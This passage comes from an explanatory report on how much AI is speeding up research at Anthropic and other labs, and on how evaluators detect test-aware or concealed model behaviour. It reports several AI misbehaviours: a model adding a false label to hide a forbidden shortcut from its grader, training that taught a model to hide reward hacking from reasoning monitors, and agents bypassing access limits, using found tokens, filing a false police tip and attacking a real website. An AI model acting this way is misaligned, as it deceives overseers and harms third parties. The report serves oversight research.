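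Surveys avoid the problem of refusals but again rely on self-assessment. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI in early 2026. The median answers were 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for the value of their work, depending on how METR phrased the question. Speed can rise more than value because people also use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have considered worth doing.

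Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

### What eight times more code implies

Work records do not depend on memory, but they still require interpretation. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI judge to read 5,305 transcripts from seven METR employees and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. Comparing these estimates with the time the employees spent gave time-savings factors of 1.5 to 13. METR treats such figures as an upper bound on productivity gains.

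Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that the increase still implies that each researcher's productivity more than doubled, but others at METR disagree (Kwa, 2026).

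Kwa's simplest model treats research as a combination of code and everything else, such as planning experiments and writing:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code output rises by a factor of 8, other work stays the same and β is 0.5, then

gain = 8^0.5 = 2.8.

Kwa's estimate of the overall gain barely changes with how easily code and other work substitute for each other. It is 2.75 if they are hard to substitute and 2.91 if they are easy to substitute. In the first case, researchers will move time away from coding, so an eightfold rise in code means that AI makes each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. In the second, they will code for most of the day, so a fivefold rise per hour is enough to produce the same amount of code.

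The answer depends much more on β, which Kwa set at 0.5 after asking people what seemed reasonable, and on whether AI uses more lines of code for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.83 times as many lines per task with AI, with an interval of 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa's formula gives these gains:

| Time spent coding before AI | All lines count equally | AI code is 1.83 times as long |
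|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 2.8 |

The trial also shows that line counts can be very misleading. Developers wrote 1.83 times as many lines in 1.19 times as much time, so lines written per hour rose by about half while tasks completed per hour fell by 16%. The line count comes from only 10 of the developers, and the tools have improved greatly since the trial. Longer code is also unlikely to explain the whole eightfold rise, because output per person at Anthropic more than tripled between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, when AI was already writing most of the code.

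Some of the extra code may have little value. Kwa describes colleagues who used AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of all the dependencies in a project. He estimates a gain of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone. A gain above two is plausible, but the estimate depends on an assumed β and a rough correction for length. Nobody has tested the formula on researchers whose true gains are known.

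A company does not speed up as much as its individual researchers do, because research also needs computing power. Kwa cites an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of research is proportional to

(researchers' output)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45.

A 2.8-fold gain for every researcher would then raise the company's pace by a factor of only about 1.8.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

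METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* combined several kinds of evidence. Between August and October, its researchers examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing records, staff surveys and counts of code, and interviewed about 15 key employees. thezvi quotes the main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

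| Evidence | Increase | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Covers tasks that are easy to check |
| Productivity reported by staff | About 12 times | Quick, informal answers |
| METR's overall judgment of the pace | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) | Most of the best evidence is secret |

METR's figure of 1.9 compares the growth rate of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index with its rate before October 2025. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

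The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the 12-fold figure came from interviews and informal polls on the company's Slack. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Staff had put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. By Greenblatt's formula, even a true 12-fold gain for every researcher would speed up the company only about fourfold.

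METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but called that figure highly uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplied it by 2 / 1.2, or 1.67. Under Greenblatt's formula, that would require a gain of about 2.5 times per researcher, which is also Kwa's estimate. The match is encouraging, but it isn't independent confirmation because METR also had Anthropic's code counts, and both figures are uncertain enough that they could agree by luck.

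Other explanations could account for part of the acceleration. METR thought causes other than AI had played a large role in late 2025, and that progress before then might have been unusually slow. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. The arrival of reasoning models is a less likely cause. Epoch AI links them to the industry's acceleration in 2024, but METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, already includes most of that faster progress.

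Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence behind METR's judgment. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

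Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. It could tell them which findings depended on redacted evidence. According to thezvi, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming its own view. AI companies do not pay METR for its work, but they do give it access to their models. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's researchers did not all agree.

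In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, though it was less confident of this than before because its tests were saturating (Benzinga (2026)). After seeing Anthropic's private data, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

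### Nine-minute tasks at Google

OpenAI and Google have published their AI agents' success rates on real tasks inside the two companies, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses these figures to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. Google's agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes and, after Naam's adjustments, OpenAI's did so on tasks of about 16 minutes. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

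Part of the gap comes from how each side measures time. Benchmarks usually use the time a skilled programmer who is new to the project would take, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to 10 times as fast. If specialists were 10 times as fast, the gaps would shrink to factors of about 4 and 3.

Failures unrelated to task length could explain much of the rest. With METR's curve for time horizons and β = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours. If 15% of real tasks fail regardless of length because the instructions are unclear or the tools are broken, the model must succeed on 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall, which it can do only for tasks of up to 1 hour. If 19% of tasks fail for such reasons, the limit drops to 12 minutes. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for these failures and says his conclusions still hold, but near 80% a small error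 in the adjustment makes a large difference.

These failures are still part of real work, so they support Naam's main point. His claim that the gap is widening has weaker support because it relies on OpenAI's data from June to October, when employees may have given the agents messier tasks as the models improved. In Anthropic's records, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, although another copy of Claude judged the results. To separate the effect of better models from that of harder tasks, a company could give each new model the same sample of real tasks.

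Help with short tasks can also add up to a large gain. Suppose a researcher gives an agent 50 nine-minute tasks, which would take 7.5 hours by hand. Describing and checking each one takes 3 minutes, or 2.5 hours in total. The agent fails at 10 of them, and the researcher takes another 1.5 hours to redo those. The work takes 4 hours instead of 7.5, so the researcher is almost twice as fast, even though the agent is reliable only on tasks of up to nine minutes. This is consistent with METR's interviews at Anthropic, where staff said that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people. Naam's figures are good evidence against the claim that AI can already do a researcher's job alone, but they are compatible with a doubling in the pace of research.

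## What can indicate how an AI system behaves when it knows it is being tested?

Proving a theorem during a test shows that a model can prove it, even if the model suspects it is being tested. Good conduct is harder to interpret, because a model that obeys a rule during a test may do so everywhere or only where it expects someone to check. Examiners have to infer how it behaves in ordinary work from other evidence, which the model's training can also distort.

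Rare misconduct is also hard to rule out. If a model breaks no rules in 1,000 tests, an examiner can be 95% confident that it breaks them less than about 0.3% of the time under those conditions. That still allows up to about 3,000 violations in a million tasks, and the limit applies to real work only if the model behaves the same way there.

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 900 of 1,000 tests and never breaks a certain rule in those, but breaks it in 10 of the other 100. The overall rate is 1%, though the rate in real work could be close to 10%. An examiner who knew which tests the model had suspected could calculate a separate rate for each group and find the higher one. The comparison would be fair only if the groups were otherwise alike, and the tests that a model fails to recognise may also give it less temptation to break the rule.

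### Readings of internal activity

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which it transforms step by step before choosing each token. In May 2026 Anthropic published a tool that translates these numbers into words. According to Infobae's *Una IA que aprendió a hacer trampa* (2026), the readings indicated that Claude suspected it was being tested in 16% of behaviour tests and 26% of programming tests, but almost never in real conversations. Claude said so less than 1% of the time. An examiner who read only its text would have missed at least 15 of every 16 suspicions in the behaviour tests.

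In one test, Claude learned that an engineer called Kyle was about to shut it down, and found information it could use to blackmail him. It did not blackmail him, and its visible reasoning consisted of ethical arguments. But a tool for reading Claude's internal reasoning indicated that Claude thought the scenario seemed designed to manipulate it. Its restraint is therefore weak evidence of what it would do to a real engineer. In another test, an early version of Claude took a forbidden programming shortcut and added a false label to its code to hide this from the grader. The tool found reasoning about how to deceive the grader that did not appear in the visible answer.

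A translation into words can be fluent but wrong, so these readings need checking. Anthropic was able to check one case against independent evidence. An early version of the model sometimes replied in Russian to people who wrote in English, and the readings indicated that it had guessed from small clues, such as the word "vodka", that the person really spoke Russian. Researchers then traced the habit to faulty training data, which paired questions translated into English with answers in the original language. This supports the reading, because the fault in the data didn't depend on what the tool reported. But one success is little evidence of how often the tool is wrong about whether a model suspects it is being tested.

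The suspicion figures alone do not establish Infobae's conclusion that Claude adjusts its behaviour when it thinks it is being examined. However, Anthropic has reported a "moderate effect" for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to Upstox, an Indian financial site, the model generally complied better with safety expectations when it suspected scrutiny. Anthropic did not think this hid important problems, partly because it also had internal readings and records from pilot use.

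### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use automated monitors to search it for signs of misconduct. The written reasoning is easier to read than internal activity, but training can change it without improving the model's behavior.

Google found an example in a small training run that was not part of any released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and training strengthens whichever habit raises the score. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

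| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Open discussion of shortcuts, counted by hacking-related words | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who counted only the words would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was probably taking more shortcuts. If shortcuts increased in proportion to their signs, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end. On that assumption, unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned shortcuts fell from 89 to 80. That 10% fall is too small to explain the 61% fall in the words, so the model may also have written less about each shortcut, or stopped discussing shortcuts that it considered and rejected.

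Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the model's reasoning. The hacking-related words stayed about as frequent throughout that run, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. Two runs are a small sample, and the signs of shortcuts are themselves a proxy. But *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, had reported a similar pattern. Light pressure on written reasoning produced better-behaved models, while strong pressure taught them to hide their intent and keep cheating, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

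Models are much worse at disguising their reasoning on request. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a March 2026 study that asked more than 13 models to do things such as answer a genetics question without writing "chromosome" in their reasoning. Success rates ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, and most were below 10%. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the rates by at most four percentage points. The study measured what models can do when asked, whereas the Gemini run involved repeated rewards, so a low score doesn't show that training left a model's reasoning intact.

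The scores also vary between developers. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any current model, which nobody knew at its release because the test did not yet exist. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi writes that the newer Argon model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive, but that doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. Written reasoning may therefore be better evidence when a task is hard enough that the model needs to write out its working.

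Incomplete reasoning can still be useful. In an April 2025 experiment that Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes, Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned this only 25% of the time. A monitor with that detection rate would miss three-quarters of individual cases. But if a model took a forbidden shortcut in 20 separate runs, and each mention were independent of the others, the chance of at least one mention would be

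1 − 0.75²⁰ = 99.7%.

The same reasoning could thus reveal a habit but was not reliable enough to stop a particular action. *Monitoring Monitorability*, another OpenAI paper, makes the related argument that reasoning need not faithfully record everything the model computed, as long as a monitor can use it to identify the behaviour in question.

### Tests built from real user tasks

Examiners can also make a test harder to recognise by using real users' tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used 50,000 random prompts from AI Studio, a Google service for developers, after removing personal details. Automatic raters then searched the models' reasoning and answers for several kinds of unwanted behaviour. The team warns that many of the cases the raters flagged were probably false alarms.

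False alarms are a serious problem when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves on 50 of 50,000 prompts, or 1 in 1,000. A rater that catches 90% of these finds 45. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless answers, it adds about 500 false alarms, so only about 8% of the flagged answers are real cases. People can check the flagged answers by hand, or give two models the same prompts and compare how often each is flagged. The rater's errors cancel out in this comparison only if the rater makes them equally often for both models.

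Using real prompts does not remove every clue that a system is being tested. The gaps left by deleted names could be one. A single prompt also lacks the files, websites and colleagues that an agent would encounter over a long task. An examiner who simulates them may bring back the artificial details that the real prompt was supposed to avoid.

Models sometimes suspect they are being tested even during real work. According to Exame, a November 2026 OpenAI study found that six models voiced this suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of runs of one test and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Tests built from real tasks are meant to reproduce ordinary use, so they should aim for the same rate of suspicion. OpenAI already reports results on representative production prompts alongside its standard safety tests, but an agent that can act on its answers may still behave differently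 when given similar prompts.

### Records of conduct in actual use

Records of real actions avoid the need to imitate the world. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of action by Claude models on real websites and servers:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting sensitive forms
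- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic judged the impact of the cases it found to be minimal. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that most involved persistence, in which Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. In one, Claude Mythos 5 found access tokens in a file that a local government's property map sends to every visitor, and used them to query the map's server directly.

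In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions told it not to log in or share personal information but did not mention submitting forms. The record of the submission shows what Claude did but not why, so Anthropic had to interpret the transcript, with all the difficulties of relying on written reasoning. Anthropic thought Claude had been making up example content and was not trying to deceive anyone.

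Claude sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. The police had marked it as spam. A count of known incidents in August would have omitted this one, so a recent fall in known incidents may only mean that investigators have not found the latest ones yet.

The report covers only Anthropic's evaluations and internal work, so "actual use" here excludes what Claude did for millions of customers, whose tasks and safeguards may be different. Its cases also belong to categories that investigators had learned to look for. Misconduct that resembles ordinary work, such as plausible but deliberately poor research, could go unnoticed even with a complete transcript.

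The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers earlier and more serious incidents, in which Claude models reached the open internet through a configuration error. Their instructions had said that the environment was simulated and had no internet access. One model attacked a real company's website in four runs. Although these attacks were real, they are poor evidence of what the same models would do if they knew that their targets were real.

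A person reading one transcript a minute, without a break, would need about 900 years to read 481 million of them. Companies therefore rely on automated monitors, and their records leave out whatever the monitors miss. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That rate could still mean up to 1,000 attempts in ten million completions, plus any that the monitor missed.

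Outside reports help fill such gaps. The Philadelphia police published their own account of the false tip. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the US government now requires AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents. An affected organisation can check its own server logs, which do not depend on the company's monitor, but only if the company found the incident or the organisation noticed something itself.

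### Assurances from the developer

A transcript does not show whether training penalised certain words, so outside evaluators have to ask the developer, who is better placed to know. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, an AI reviewer read the model's reasoning and caught many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI then answered METR's questions in an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that the capability scores and monitoring results were not misleading.

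The checklist helped check the other evidence. If a model's reasoning contains no plan to underperform, the model may have no such plan, or training may have taught it not to write the plan down. A credible assurance that no such training took place makes the second explanation less likely. Engineers at Fukushima similarly rejected the water gauge's reading because no water was being pumped.

But a developer's honest assurance can be wrong. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the system that calculated its rewards. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. If an evaluator had asked then whether such exposure had occurred, Anthropic could have denied it in good faith.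 Evaluators would be better protected if they could inspect the training logs and code themselves.

The developer also has an interest in how the answers look. METR evaluated a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. METR disclosed this at the top of the account. It expects its approach to need considerable work as models become more capable.

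### How independent the sources are

A model's internal activity, written reasoning and actions all come from the same network, and one training process shaped them. If that process taught the model to conceal misconduct, several of these sources of evidence could become misleading at once, like sensors controlled by one attacker.

In an invented case, four sources each have a two-thirds chance of exposing a model that misbehaves, and none ever accuses a good model. If their errors are independent, a bad model passes all four with a probability of (1/3)⁴, or 1 in 81, so four clean results favour a good model by a factor of 81. Now suppose that there is a 10% chance that training has taught the bad model a form of concealment that defeats every source. The probability that it passes becomes

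0.1 + 0.9 × (1/81) = 0.11,

and the factor falls from 81 to 9. Adding more sources with the same weakness could never raise it above 10.

Developers can keep a source of evidence partly independent by not using it in training. According to thezvi, Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. But if a developer keeps adjusting its training until the monitors find nothing, it may indirectly select a model whose misconduct the monitors cannot detect. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining both a developer's internal incidents and whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse problems.

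A monitor can also share a weakness with the model it monitors. In a simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as the monitor, missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. AISI warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. Shared blind spots may not be the cause here, since a persuasive explanation could also mislead an unrelated monitor. Testing another company's model on the same transcripts would help distinguish the two causes, but OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning.

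### Models with planted faults

Researchers can measure how well these sources work by training a model to misbehave in a particular way, then checking whether an examiner who does not know about the fault can find it. The planted fault serves the same purpose as the trusted record in the blind plutonium trial at Trawsfynydd.

Suppose examiners try their method on 40 models, 20 of which have a planted fault, and it flags 16 of the faulty models and 2 of the sound ones. A faulty model then has a 20% chance of a clean result and a sound one has a 90% chance, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.22. If an examiner thought beforehand that a new model had a 20% chance of such a fault, a clean result would lower that to about 5%. Without the trial, the examiner would have had to guess how far to lower it.

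In some experiments, researchers have taught models to suppress an ability and to avoid the behaviour that reinforcement learning would need to restore it. Because they had measured the ability beforehand, they could tell whether further training recovered all of it. An ordinary evaluation has no such earlier measurement, and a model that hides an ability can look the same as one that lacks it.

Planted faults provide only partial ground truth because natural faults may differ from them. Brief extra training may produce a fault that is unusually easy to find, or one that examiners would never meet in practice. Other researchers have therefore let a fault develop under more realistic conditions. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from real production training. Once it was cheating in more than 2% of attempts, its scores for misaligned behaviour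 began to rise on all six tests. The researchers knew when the cheating had started, but they had not chosen all the other changes that came with it, so they still had to rely on tests to find out how extensive those changes were.
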